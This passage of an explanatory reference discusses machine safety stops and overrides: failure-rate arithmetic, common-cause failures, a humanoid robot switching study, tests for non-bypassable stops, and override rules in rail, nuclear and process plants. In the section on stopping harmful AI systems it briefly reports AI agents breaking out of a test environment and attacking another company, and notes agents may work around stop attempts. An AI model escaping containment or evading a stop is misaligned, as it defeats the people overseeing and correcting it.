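The accident rate has risen two-hundredfold, and almost all of it comes from the gap in coverage. Halving the gap would halve the rate, but making the better layer ten times more reliable would have no noticeable effect. A safety layer's failure rate is therefore of little use for judging the machine's safety without an estimate of how many of the dangerous demands the layer covers.

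Returning to full coverage, suppose operators bypass the better layer 2% of the time, about a week a year. If demands are equally likely at any time, the layer is missing for 2% of them and fails on 1% of the rest, so it fails on 2.98% in total:

0.1 × 0.0298 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0003 accidents a year.

The rate has roughly tripled, although the bypass lasts only a week. But suppose that half of all demands fall within that week. The better layer then fails on 50.5% of demands:

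0.1 × 0.505 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005 accidents a year, or one in 200 years.

That is about fifty times the original rate, but the time in bypass is the same, so a record of bypass hours would show no difference between the two cases. A compensating measure that independently catches nine in ten demands during the bypass would reduce the rate to about 0.00055, still more than five times the original.

The figure of one half is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect demands and bypasses to coincide. A monitor stops a machine when a measurement is close to a limit, so people ask to lift a stop when a hazard is more likely than usual to be present. Start-up and maintenance often require a bypass, and both put the machine into unusual states, sometimes with people close by. Dust or glare can cause a false alarm on one sensor while also misleading the neural network. However, a technician who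 bypasses a sensor while the whole machine is locked off may face almost no demands. The risk therefore depends on what the machine does during the bypass, not only on how long the bypass lasts.

### When layers fail together

The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. In a **common-cause failure**, a single cause disables several layers at once. If one in ten of the better layer's failures has a cause that also disables the weaker layer, the accident rate almost doubles, to 0.00019 a year. If all of them do, the rate is 0.001, ten times the rate for independent failures, and the weaker layer adds no protection.

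Shared components are an obvious source of such failures. A dirty lens disables every layer that reads the same scanner, a failed power supply can shut down two computers, and two programs on one computer both stop if the computer crashes. Software can also link layers that look separate. In Wu and colleagues' warehouse, each robot runs its own filter, but a central reasoner works out all their constraints from a shared record of facts, such as which robot carries what. A wrong entry in that record could remove a constraint that several filters need. HSE expects plant operators to keep control and safety functions independent "wherever reasonably practicable", which allows some sharing.

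Sharing a component between layers also makes a bypass more dangerous. If both layers in the example read the same scanner, bypassing it 2% of the time disables both layers for that time. Even with demands spread evenly over the year, the accident rate rises to 0.0021, twenty-one times the original. The person who approved the bypass may believe that the other layer is still working.

### A humanoid robot at a switch panel

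A laboratory study of electrical switching combines several of these problems. Operating a switch in a substation can expose a worker to an arc flash, a violent electrical discharge, which is a good reason to send a robot instead. But identical switches often sit side by side, and a slightly inaccurate movement could operate the wrong one. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) placed a safety filter between a human operator and a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with a rigid tool on its right wrist. The operator controlled the robot's arms through a virtual-reality headset.

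Before each set of attempts, the filter's software used the robot's head camera to model the scene as simple boxes. The operator chose a target switch, and the software removed that switch's box from the constraints so that the tool could touch it. The minimal-change filter then kept the tool at least 5 cm from the neighbouring switch and the walls. If the operator kept pushing at the boundary, the arm returned to its starting pose and stayed there until the operator recalibrated the system and explicitly resumed.

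The operator made 12 attempts, six from each of two standing positions. In each attempt, they first tried to operate the target and then deliberately moved the tool towards the neighbouring switch. They operated the target in ten attempts and failed in two, when they changed to the other target, which the tool on the right arm couldn't properly reach. The tool never touched the wrong switch. The filter changed the operator's command in 8.45% of eligible control cycles from the first position and 26.78% from the second, where the robot stood closer to the wall and the arm started nearer the neighbouring switch.

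Twelve attempts without a wrong contact are encouraging, but they can't establish a low failure rate. Even if the true failure rate were 22% per attempt, 12 attempts in a row would succeed about one time in twenty. The real-robot tests also had no comparison without the filter. In a separate simulation of a button-pressing task, all nine attempts were completed safely with the full filter, compared with five without it.

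The same simulation exposed a gap in the filter's specification. On the real robot, the filter lifts all constraints on the target, so any part of the tool may touch any part of the switch. When Liu and colleagues gave a simulated robot hand the same broad permission, it touched a protected part of the target or other forbidden surfaces in three of nine runs. The full filter succeeded partly because it limited the permission to one fingertip. They also tested the filter with an outdated model of the scene. The robot still pressed the button when the panel had shifted by 30 mm, but missed it when the panel had rotated by 5 degrees. Neither error led to unsafe contact, but each was tested in only one run, which is very little evidence.

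The real switches carried no electricity, so the study could not test the hazard that motivated it. An arc could disable the safety filter by damaging the cameras, joint sensors and computers it depends on. The head camera supplies both the filter's model of the scene and the operator's live view, so a fault in the camera could corrupt both.

The automatic return, which 11 of the 12 attempts triggered, moves the arm without the filter, so it relies on a starting pose well clear of the neighbouring switch. While choosing positions, Liu and colleagues found one where the starting pose was inside the 5 cm boundary, and during the study they added a check that requires 10 cm of clearance.

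When the filter found no acceptable command, it held the arm still. This happened 158 times, and 148 of the holds lasted no more than two control cycles, or about 0.04 seconds. One lasted 8.74 seconds. Another lasted 61.38 seconds and was the only one to continue until the operator asked for a manual return. In that case, the tool had moved past the edge of the neighbouring switch's box, where the filter's geometry calculation no longer worked, so the filter could not compute its constraints. Because the arm was still, the calculation failed again every cycle, and the hold had no time limit or automatic recovery. The manual return must therefore have begun without the filter's protection.

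## Which stop conditions should nobody be able to bypass?

The robot arm froze for a minute at the switch panel and moved again only because its operator could order it back to its starting pose without the filter's protection. Some stops need an override like this, but there are others where an override is more dangerous than the stop. If nobody can bypass a stop, even a person who correctly believes that the danger has passed can't override it.

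### Five tests

Suppose someone asks to lift a stop. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm if it is real and the machine moves anyway, and C the cost of staying stopped. On average, lifting the stop costs pH and keeping it costs C, so lifting it makes sense only if

p < C/H.

Suppose staying stopped would lose some work (C = 1) and a wrong override would cause a death (H = 10,000). The operator then has to be more than 99.99% sure that the danger is absent before overriding. If an independent layer would catch 99 out of 100 mistakes, the expected harm from a wrong override falls to 100, and the operator has to be only 99% sure. If there is no other layer but staying stopped is itself dangerous, C might be 1,000, and 90% is enough.

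Nobody standing in an aisle can tell whether they are 99.9% or 99.99% sure. When a safe override requires that much certainty, a rule that trusts the operator's judgement will allow mistakes whose harm far outweighs the benefit of the good decisions. Refusing everyone is then the better rule, but only if H is very high, C is low and the requester has no way to show that p is tiny. The following five tests state those conditions in detail. They are this reference's own synthesis, and no single standard discussed here lists them together.

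1. The harm is grave and irreversible, such as a death or a crushed limb.
2. No independent layer remains behind the stop.
3. The requester cannot check that the danger is absent.
4. There is no time for human judgement: if lifting the stop was a mistake, the harm would follow before anyone could notice and step in.
5. The stop reliably reaches a safe state.

A stop should be non-bypassable only if it passes all five tests. A stop that fails one may still need strict control, and the test it fails suggests what kind. For example, if the requester can check for the danger, the system can require them to.

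The table shows the results of the tests for six stop conditions on the warehouse truck. These results are based on the assumptions that the load is secure, the brakes engage when the power fails, and the scanner is the only thing on the truck that detects people.

| Stop condition | Grave harm? | Nothing behind it? | Requester unable to check? | No time to step in? | Safe when stopped? | Non-bypassable? |
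|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner detects an object while the truck is moving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until standstill |
| Someone has pressed the red button | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until a person checks and resets it at the truck |
| Brakes fail their test at the start of a shift | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until repaired |
| Scanner fails its self-test | Yes | Yes | No | No, at walking pace | Yes | No |
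| Camera images look unlike the training data | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Battery is nearly empty | No | No | No | No | Usually | No |

Nobody should be able to bypass the scanner's stop while the truck is moving, but that changes once it has stopped. At 3 m/s, the truck crosses the scanner's three-metre zone in one second, which leaves no time to check whether the object is a person or a strip of packaging film. Once the truck has stopped, a worker can walk round the film and look behind it, so the stop no longer meets the third test. A remote assistant and the neural network still can't check, because both rely on the truck's own cameras. Whether a stop can be overridden can therefore depend on who is asking.

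Someone may press the red button because of a hazard that no sensor covers, so anyone else has to find out why it was pressed before judging whether the danger has gone. The brake test is the table's clearest case of a stop condition that nobody should be able to bypass, because every other protection on the truck relies on the brakes, and nobody can tell by looking how much force they will deliver.

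The scanner's self-test can fail because of a dirty lens, for example. An engineer can then walk beside the truck, watching the aisle in the scanner's place and holding a control that stops the truck when released. When unfamiliar images cause the stop, the scanner still covers the floor ahead but not the space at head height, so an override should keep the truck slow.

### Rules that already work this way

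The emergency stop comes closest to an absolute rule. Under *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), it must work at all times and take priority over every other function in every operating mode. Once someone presses the button, the stop holds and no start command may take effect until a person deliberately resets it. The one limit on its priority is that it must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of a trapped person.

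Most of the five tests don't affect this rule. The standard applies however severe the harm would be and whatever other safety layers the machine has. The safe state does matter, but the designer must provide for it by making the machine stop without creating additional hazards, if necessary through a set shutdown sequence, so that the person at the button can press it without weighing the consequences. ISO exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It also allows a button to cover only part of a linked production line if stopping the whole line could create new hazards.

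IEEE 603, the American standard for safety systems in nuclear power plants, requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. In *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission directs its reviewers to check the plant's logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which keep the action going even if the trip signal disappears. A seal-in may include a time delay, and it need not engage until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, provided the system still responds fast enough.

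On the truck, a latch would keep the brakes on until standstill, as in the table, even if a person stepped out of the scanner's view halfway through the stop. IEEE 603's clause on completion still allows for deliberate operator intervention, and the standard separately permits operating bypasses for certain plant conditions.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation is stricter about the first minutes of an accident. Its guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) sets a period of about 30 minutes, starting when the plant indicates to operators that a safety system is needed. During that period, operators should not be able to disable or moderate a correctly working safety system while the protection signal still calls for it. They may start a safety system by hand before it starts automatically, and they may act if it fails.

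ONR explains that operators are most likely to make mistakes immediately after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation. The 30-minute figure is a design principle, not the result of a systematic analysis of how long operators need, and the guidance allows operators of simpler facilities to argue for something else. The reasoning behind the figure refines the third test, because an operator in a control room has far more information than a worker in an aisle but may still be unable to check that the danger is absent, having not had time to make sense of it all.

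A companion guide, ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), defines an override as a manual action that prevents an automatic one. It states that safety systems should not include overrides, but sets conditions for any that exist. Nobody should be able to override the systems that make or keep a reactor subcritical, a state in which its chain reaction dies away. Overriding cooling or containment should be possible only after a demonstration that there is no other way to avoid more severe consequences.

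The guide does not explain the difference, but the fifth test suggests a reason. Shutting down the chain reaction almost always makes a reactor safer, but a containment kept sealed while its pressure climbs can rupture, so operators may have to vent it. Both documents are advice to inspectors, who may accept a well-argued exception.

### European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of stopping powers, points out that the Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence, or under what conditions the system may resume. Article 14 also has no rule about who may bypass the stop.

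The article does not apply yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 will not apply directly to the warehouse truck on either date. The amendments moved machinery to a part of the Act under which only certain provisions apply directly, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. The European Commission must write the relevant requirements into machinery law in time for them to apply from 2 August 2028. Cooley, a law firm, says the change was made because AI that serves as a safety component of a machine could otherwise have had to comply with both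 the Act and machinery law.

The truck's emergency stop falls under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. The Regulation requires the emergency stop to be available in every operating mode and to stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. This closely follows the Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the British edition of ISO 13850, names the Directive as the law that the standard supports. The rules for automatic protective stops are weaker, because the Regulation's conditions for the mode selector let an operator disable a protective device if other measures take its place.

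So EU law comes close to making the red button impossible to bypass, but not the scanner. Under the five tests, both would be treated the same way while the truck is moving.

### When the stop itself does harm

One argument against non-bypassable stops is that stopping some machines is dangerous. A chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control while it runs. Perez writes that an abrupt halt may let these escape all at once, through a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Engineers therefore design a sequenced shutdown, in which valves, pumps and heaters change state in a set order. US workplace-safety law similarly requires a court that halts an operation because of an imminent danger to let the operator shut it down in a safe and orderly manner.

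Because stopping a plant takes skill, the law also restricts who may do it. California's refinery rules, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, let every employee recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. Anyone may press the stop button on an escalator, but an emergency stop can throw riders off their feet, so some escalators use a gentler "glide stop" for ordinary halts.

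The problem is clearer in a balancing robot, which stays upright only while its motors make constant small corrections, and falls if it loses power. When a rigid body 1.3 metres tall topples from upright, its top hits the floor at about 6 m/s, fast enough to injure someone beside it. ISO 13850 allows for a controlled stop, in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest, so the robot could crouch before switching off. But this relies on the robot's balance software. If that software has failed, the designer has to choose between letting the robot fall and keeping it powered when it may not stop.

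Halting a software agent seldom puts anyone in physical danger, but it can leave the agent's work in a harmful state. If an agent moving records between databases stops after deleting them from one and before writing them to the other, the records are lost. As Perez notes, a halted agent also leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. A clean stop has to close each of them.

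In all these cases, the usual answer is to improve the stop before deciding whether to protect it from override. A plant can reasonably prevent overrides of a well-designed shutdown sequence. But if its only stop is an abrupt loss of power, the plant fails the fifth test, and making that stop non-bypassable would leave operators no way to avoid the hazard. Better design can't resolve the case where a stop is safe on nearly every occasion but harmful on one that nobody foresaw.

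### A prescribing alert that was almost impossible to dismiss

Doctors often dismiss warnings from prescribing software. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of an alert that clinicians could hardly override, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to order warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause serious bleeding.

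The trial began in August 2006 at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. It randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to either the nearly hard stop or the standard practice. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes, which was the case for 111 of 194 alerts (57%) in the nearly hard stop group and 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group.

The investigators ended the trial early, in February 2007, because the alert had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

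The alert clearly changed what clinicians ordered. It is harder to tell whether it did more harm than good, because the trial measured prescriptions, not bleeding, and four delays have to be weighed against an unknown number of bleeds the alert may have prevented. The trial also can't show what a complete block would do, because clinicians reordered the drug within ten minutes after 83 of the 194 alerts.

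Under the five tests, this stop should not have been locked. Bleeding can be severe, but pharmacists review orders and blood tests can reveal the interaction before the patient bleeds, so other safety layers remain and there is usually time to step in. The clinician can examine the patient and knows why they need the drug. Refusing a drug also doesn't make a patient with a serious infection safe.

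### Who should have the final word?

Some people object on principle to stops that nobody can bypass. They argue that designers can't foresee everything, so someone present and accountable must always be able to act. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers automatic emergency braking in passenger cars and vans, follows this view by requiring that the driver be able to interrupt the braking, for example by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

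The tests lead to the same conclusion as the Regulation here. The driver requesting the override can often check whether the obstacle is only a shadow or a plastic bag. The stop also doesn't reliably reach a safe state, because full braking on a motorway can cause a collision from behind.

However, a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake sends the car the same signal as a driver who has correctly judged the alarm to be false. As detection improves, false alarms become rarer, and a larger share of the driver's interruptions will be mistakes. The case for letting the driver interrupt the braking is therefore strong when detection is poor and weakens as it improves, unless designers find a signal that a panicking driver would not give by accident. By contrast, Perez mentions certified flight-control systems that already override the crew outright.

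American nuclear law seems at first to support giving humans final authority even where the stakes are highest. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if the action is immediately necessary to protect public health and safety and no adequate action that the licence allows is immediately apparent. At an operating reactor, a licensed senior operator must approve the departure beforehand, and the plant must report any departure from its technical specifications to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

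But this rule only gives operators legal permission to depart from a licence condition. It doesn't require the plant to fit a switch that defeats every interlock, so operators still can't disable a protection that has no bypass. The two rules are therefore compatible. The law can excuse an operator who breaks a written limit to save lives, while the equipment blocks the few actions that would almost always be mistakes. Someone who believes humans should have final authority may find this unsatisfying, because permission is of little use to an operator who can't act on it.

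The two sides disagree largely about whether more people would die because a stop could not be bypassed in a rare emergency its designers did not foresee, or because someone bypassed it in the mistaken belief that they were in such an emergency. Mistaken bypasses would very probably cause more deaths with a reactor's shutdown system, but they may not with a car's emergency brake.

### Correcting a stop that is wrong

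A stop that nobody can bypass may be built to a wrong specification. ONR calls the requirements specification a common and easily overlooked source of error, especially in complex systems that nobody can test completely. Engineers have to correct such an error when the system is not operating.

Suppose the truck's brake test requires more force than the truck needs, so trucks with good brakes fail it every morning. The warehouse takes them out of service until engineers have corrected the required force and repeated the safety checks. The engineers can fix the error without anyone bypassing the stop, because a parked truck harms nobody in the meantime.

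This arrangement works only if redesign is kept separate from operation. If a supervisor can send a new brake figure to trucks while they are driving, the supervisor can in effect bypass the stop condition. A redesign requires taking the machine out of service, getting approval from someone other than the person who wants it moving, and repeating the verification. Even then, each correction carries some risk, since ONR warns that the change process is itself a significant way for a safety system to degrade.

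Redesign corrects needless stops far more readily than missing ones, because people complain within minutes when a truck won't move, but nobody complains about a hazard the monitor missed until there is an accident. Redesign is also too slow for an emergency. If a fire breaks out while a truck with a failed brake test is blocking the exit, nobody can wait for new software. In the Philadelphia trial, four patients had already waited for their drugs by the time the investigators removed the faulty rule from outside.

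Designers can provide a second way to reach a safe state without lifting the stop. On a driverless truck, a mechanical release could disengage the brakes while locking out the motor, so that people can push the truck clear by hand. The release creates other hazards, such as the truck rolling away on a slope, but it can't restore automatic driving. A stop that nobody can bypass is then tolerable even if its conditions are specified with considerable error. Otherwise, it is tolerable only where the machine can stand still indefinitely without endangering anyone.

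### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Rules about bypassing a stop matter only if a stop exists and someone uses it. Perez distinguishes four types of stop, in roughly rising order of difficulty:

- The simple stop, such as an escalator's button, deals with a visible hazard, and anyone may use it. It can still fail. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later.
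- The sequenced stop, as in a process plant, has to follow a set order.
- The networked stop, as on a railway, also affects the trains behind and around the one that halts, so passengers, drivers and controllers all have a part in it.
- The distributed stop applies to AI agents that act through many services at once. The developer, the deployer and the company that runs the servers can each halt a part of the system, but none of them can halt all of it, and the agent may work around the attempt.

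An incident in July 2026 illustrates the last type. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful system by having two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, under a protocol fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents analyzed, about 80% involved no stop. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, people mostly lacked the legal authority to intervene in informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and fraud, and mostly lacked the technical means to intervene in physical harms and cases involving agents. Stops were more common for more autonomous systems.

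The 80% figure calls for some caution because the database contains only reported harms. If someone stopped a system before it caused harm, the database has no entry for it, so the true share of dangerous systems that someone stopped is probably higher. News reports may also leave out a stop that happened.

The coding method adds uncertainty because two language models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake. Their agreement therefore shows that the coding is consistent, but not that it is correct. This risk is greatest when they judge whether anyone could have stopped the system, because they must infer what would have happened, often from a short article. The broad finding that most reported harms were not interrupted would hold even with a fair amount of miscoding. The split between cases where people lacked the authority to stop the system and cases where they lacked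 the means is less certain.

Perez also examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping. None gives a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may start again.

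## How should a system handle an operator's request to override a stop?

European railways already have detailed rules on who may lift a stop, under what conditions and for how long. The European Train Control System (ETCS) gives each train permission to run as far as a certain point, the end of authority (EOA). If the train passes that point without a new permission, onboard equipment brakes it automatically, which is called a trip. Sometimes a train has to pass the point anyway, for example when a signalling fault prevents a new permission from reaching it.

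### Passing the end of authority

Under *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, part of a driver's handbook from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), a signaller who is not on the train must first give the driver a formal order, European Instruction 1, for the specific end of authority (EOA), along with any instructions for the movement, such as a speed restriction. European Instruction 7, a permission to start under the driver's own responsibility, also allows an override. The driver checks the speed limit, presses the override button and then presses a second button for the EOA.

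The second button works only when three conditions hold:

- The train is travelling no faster than a limit that each country sets.
- The on-board equipment is in a permitted mode. These are full supervision, limited supervision, on sight, staff responsible, shunting, unfitted, national system, post trip, automatic driving and, at ETCS level 2 only, stand-by.
- The equipment has validated train data and a train running number.

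The override isn't available in trip mode, so a driver can't use it to cut automatic braking short. The rules forbid an override without an order from the signaller, but the system doesn't check for one, so the button would still work for a driver who acted on an order meant for another train.

While the override is active, the driver's display shows a symbol and the train must stay below a special speed limit, also set nationally. The override ends as soon as any one of these events occurs:

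1. A set time runs out.
2. The train has run a set distance.
3. The train passes the former end of authority.
4. The train receives a stop order while in staff responsible or shunting mode.
5. The train receives a new permission to proceed.
6. The train exceeds the distance allowed in staff responsible mode.
7. The equipment switches to trip, limited supervision, on sight or shunting mode.

In the unfitted and national-system modes, only the time and distance limits apply.

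Suppose a country limits an override to 60 seconds and 200 metres, and a train is standing 150 metres before the end of authority. At 8 m/s, the train passes that point after about 19 seconds, which ends the override. If it covers only 100 metres in the first minute, the override expires with the train 50 metres short. The stop then applies again, and the driver has to reactivate the override to pass it.

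### What the driver takes over

After passing the point, the train usually continues in staff responsible mode. According to ERA's *Staff responsible (SR)*, the equipment still enforces a ceiling speed, a maximum distance and the direction of travel, and it trips a train that runs too far. The override removes the assurance that the line ahead is clear, so the driver must check that the track is free and the points are correctly set, and must obey lineside signals and speed boards.

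The driver normally has to run on sight, which means driving slowly enough to stop short of any vehicle or obstacle on the visible stretch of track, except an obstacle that unexpectedly enters the track within the stopping distance. Local rules may exempt the driver from running on sight if the signaller can establish that the track is clear.

The driver can loosen the remaining limits. At a standstill in this mode, the driver can enter a new speed and distance limit, and the driver's speed limit takes precedence over the national one. If an entry fails the range check, the driver can still force it through by holding the confirmation button for two seconds. This is a threshold change like the ones discussed earlier, and the main safeguard is a rule that makes the driver responsible for entering reasonable values. Activating the override again in this mode also restarts the distance count,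 so the signaller is largely responsible for preventing a driver from using several overrides in a row.

### Bypasses at a nuclear plant

Some protections at a nuclear plant make sense only in certain states. A trip on low pressure, for example, would prevent start-up, because a cold plant is at low pressure. IEEE 603 allows an operating bypass of such protections only while certain conditions, called permissives, hold, such as pressure below a set value. If the permissives do not hold, the safety system must prevent the bypass or start the protective action. If they stop holding during a bypass, the system must automatically remove the bypass, restore the permitted conditions or start the protective action. The NRC takes automatic removal to mean that the reactor operator has no role in it, although the operator may act to prevent an unnecessary trip.

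This is better than a timer in one respect, because rising pressure restores the protection when it becomes necessary, however long the start-up takes.

A maintenance bypass lets technicians repair or test part of a system that is still needed. Many protection systems have four measuring channels and act when any two of them detect a problem. If one channel fails, a computer-based system should count the failure as a detection, so that one more triggers the protective action. This makes a false shutdown more likely but leaves the plant protected. If an operator has already bypassed the channel, the system instead needs two detections from the remaining three, so the protection still works but with less redundancy.

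The NRC accepts administrative rules that let only qualified staff with the control room operator's permission access bypasses. It doesn't accept test procedures that require staff to disconnect wires or install jumpers while the reactor is at power.

A newer design gives stops priority in the hardware. In NuScale's small modular reactor, which the NRC evaluated in 2025, operators can turn a switch that lets ordinary controls move safety equipment such as a containment valve. If a safety signal arrives, a circuit immediately cancels this permission and moves the equipment to its safe state. The ordinary controls work again only when the signal has gone, or when the protective action has finished and the operator has blocked the signal with an override switch. The circuit consists of discrete components, so a software error can't change which command takes priority.

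### Bypasses at a chemical plant

At a chemical plant, the hazard usually remains while a safety device is bypassed, so the process-industry standard IEC 61511 requires other measures to compensate. Elliott reports in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?* that a plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that these measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The plant must set operating limits for the bypass, including its maximum duration, and give operators instructions on what to do before the bypass, during it, and before removing it. Locks or passwords must protect the bypass switches from unauthorised use.

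The standard leaves the details to each plant. Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes the procedure at TOTAL's Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Operators there must confirm by other signs that an instrument is faulty before they bypass it, even if it has often failed in the past. They may never use a bypass when something is going wrong and nobody knows the cause.

Deshpande gives the example of a gasoline tank whose safety function closes the filling valve when the level gets too high. If the tank overflows, the gasoline could catch fire and kill someone. While the function is bypassed, the operator checks that the gasoline is going to the right tank and that the whole batch will fit. The operator also monitors the level continuously and compares its rise with the flow rate. If a level transmitter reports a fault, the operator must stop filling.

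Chevron's *Bypassing Critical Protections* (2018) requires staff to consider alternatives before bypassing a protection, and to bypass as few as possible at a time. It prohibits bypassing protections to maintain production during an upset. If no equivalent device remains, a qualified person must monitor the process continuously and be able to provide the same level of protection by hand. This is hard to meet because a person watching a gauge may be less reliable than a trip that works 99 times in 100.

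### Where the rules differ

The three industries differ most in what replaces the missing protection. A nuclear plant needs no replacement during an operating bypass, because the permissive establishes that the plant doesn't need the protection in its current state. A train that passes its end of authority may still meet another train, so the railway slows the first train and relies on its driver to keep a lookout. The refinery relies on its staff and other instruments.

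They also differ on what happens when the time runs out. ETCS restores the stop automatically. When a nuclear plant has lost redundancy through a failure or maintenance, the NRC requires operators to bring the plant to a safe condition within a specified time. A process-plant bypass can outlast its original limit with approval. At Port Arthur, a bypass may last 60 hours, after which a shift supervisor or superintendent can authorise "extended use". Chevron allows 72 hours and then requires staff to manage the bypass as a change to the plant. IEC 61511 requires a maximum time but only suggests, in a note, that plants consider enforcing it.

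The sources disagree most sharply about what to do when a measurement is beyond its trip limit while a bypass is active. Under the nuclear rule for operating bypasses, the system removes the bypass when the conditions that permit it no longer hold, even if this shuts the plant down. Elliott, of Schneider Electric, recommends his company's software partly because it can prevent operators from accidentally tripping the plant by removing a bypass in this situation. This avoids a needless shutdown if the sensor is faulty, but if the reading is correct, the software keeps the protection off when the plant most needs it. The nuclear rule is the better model for a machine that can stop safely and with little disruption, such as a warehouse truck.

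### One procedure from the three

The following eight steps are a synthesis of the railway, nuclear and process-industry rules, not a published standard.

1. **Identify the requester and their authority.** The system should check this itself, for example with a personal key, and not rely on a rule that people could forget or misunderstand.
2. **Refuse if the stop is non-bypassable.** The designers decide this in advance, using the five tests in the previous section.
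3. **Obtain evidence that does not come from the sensor that tripped.** The evidence has to establish that the danger is absent. A sensor's poor record isn't enough.
4. **Check the permissives and the remaining layers.** This includes checking for other active bypasses and for a common cause that could have weakened another layer.
5. **Grant the narrowest scope, speed, distance and time that will do the job.** The requester shouldn't be able to raise these limits during the override.
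6. **Display and log the override.** Everyone affected should see the same status. At Port Arthur, paper forms in different places could show different statuses, so the refinery introduced an electronic form. On trains, the Rail Delivery Group lists a juridical recording unit, a device that keeps records for use as evidence, among the equipment ETCS requires.
7. **End the override automatically.** It should end when it reaches any limit or when any permissive ceases to hold.
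8. **Require a deliberate reset that does not itself start motion.** Someone must first repair the fault and test the restored protection. After the reset, the machine should wait for a separate start command.

A system needs a way to end an override even if the device that requested it fails. If an operator activates a bypass from a screen and the screen then loses its link to the safety system, the bypass can stay active and the operator can't cancel it from the screen. Kenexis describes a separate key switch that lets operators remove all bypasses when this happens. Without such a switch, the safety system has to remove them automatically when the link fails, which may cause an unwanted shutdown.

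The last step follows the Machinery Regulation's rule for releasing an emergency stop, but it also has to cover power failures. Under the NRC's guidance, restoring power to safety equipment should not automatically take it out of its predefined state. Any later change should be under the operator's control, unless it responds to a valid safety signal. Switching the truck off and on again must therefore not clear the stop or set the truck moving.

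### A truck with a faulty scanner

Suppose the warehouse truck has stopped 20 metres from the repair bay because its scanner failed a self-test. The load is too heavy for anyone to push the truck by hand.

A maintenance engineer inserts a personal key, and the truck confirms that the key's holder may request this kind of override. A stop for a failed self-test can be bypassed, but the truck would refuse the same request from a remote assistant because they can't watch the aisle in the scanner's place.

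The scanner's error message isn't enough evidence, because it comes from the scanner itself. The engineer finds a crack in the scanner's window, which explains the fault. They then walk around the truck and along the route to the bay to check that nobody is there, and ask a colleague to keep people out of the aisle.

The truck next checks that it is stationary, that no other bypass is active, and that the brakes, speed limiter and red button work. It also checks the supply voltage, because a failing power supply, rather than the crack, could have caused the scanner fault and might soon affect the limiter too.

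The truck then allows a **hold-to-run** crawl, in which it moves only while the engineer keeps a control pressed. The crawl is limited to 0.3 m/s, 25 metres and two minutes. The engineer steers, and the neural network's commands do not reach the motors. Driving 20 metres at top speed takes about 67 seconds, so the time limit leaves some room for a pause.

During the crawl, a lamp on the truck flashes and the control room display shows that the scanner is not protecting anyone. The log records who made the request, the reason and the limits. The truck brakes if the engineer releases the control, the truck reaches the distance or time limit, or a permissive fails. If it stops short of the bay, the engineer has to make a new request and check the aisle again.

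In the bay, a technician replaces the scanner and checks that it detects a test object. The technician then resets the stop, but the truck does not move until someone gives a start command.

### Full bypass or crawl?

A quicker solution would be to disable the scanner's stop for half an hour and let the network drive while a colleague watches with a hand-held stop button. The table compares the two solutions, assuming the loaded truck weighs one tonne, brakes at 3 m/s² and has a normal top speed of 3 m/s, and the colleague takes one second to react.

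| | Full bypass | Hold-to-run crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 3 m/s | 0.3 m/s |
| Distance covered before the person reacts | 3 m | 30 cm |
| Braking distance | 1.5 m | 1.5 cm |
| Total stopping distance | 4.5 m | 31.5 cm |
| Energy of motion | 4,500 joules | 45 joules |
| Furthest the truck could travel under the override | 5.4 km | 25 m |
| Effect if the person stops paying attention | The truck keeps going | The truck keeps going while the control stays pressed |
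| Effect if the person drops the control | The truck keeps going | The truck stops |

Driving ten times more slowly makes the braking distance a hundred times shorter, but the distance covered before the engineer reacts only ten times shorter. At the crawl, this reaction distance makes up about 95% of the stopping distance. Brakes worn to half their normal force would add only 1.5 centimetres, whereas each additional second before the engineer reacts adds 30 centimetres, so the crawl's safety depends mainly on the engineer's attention.

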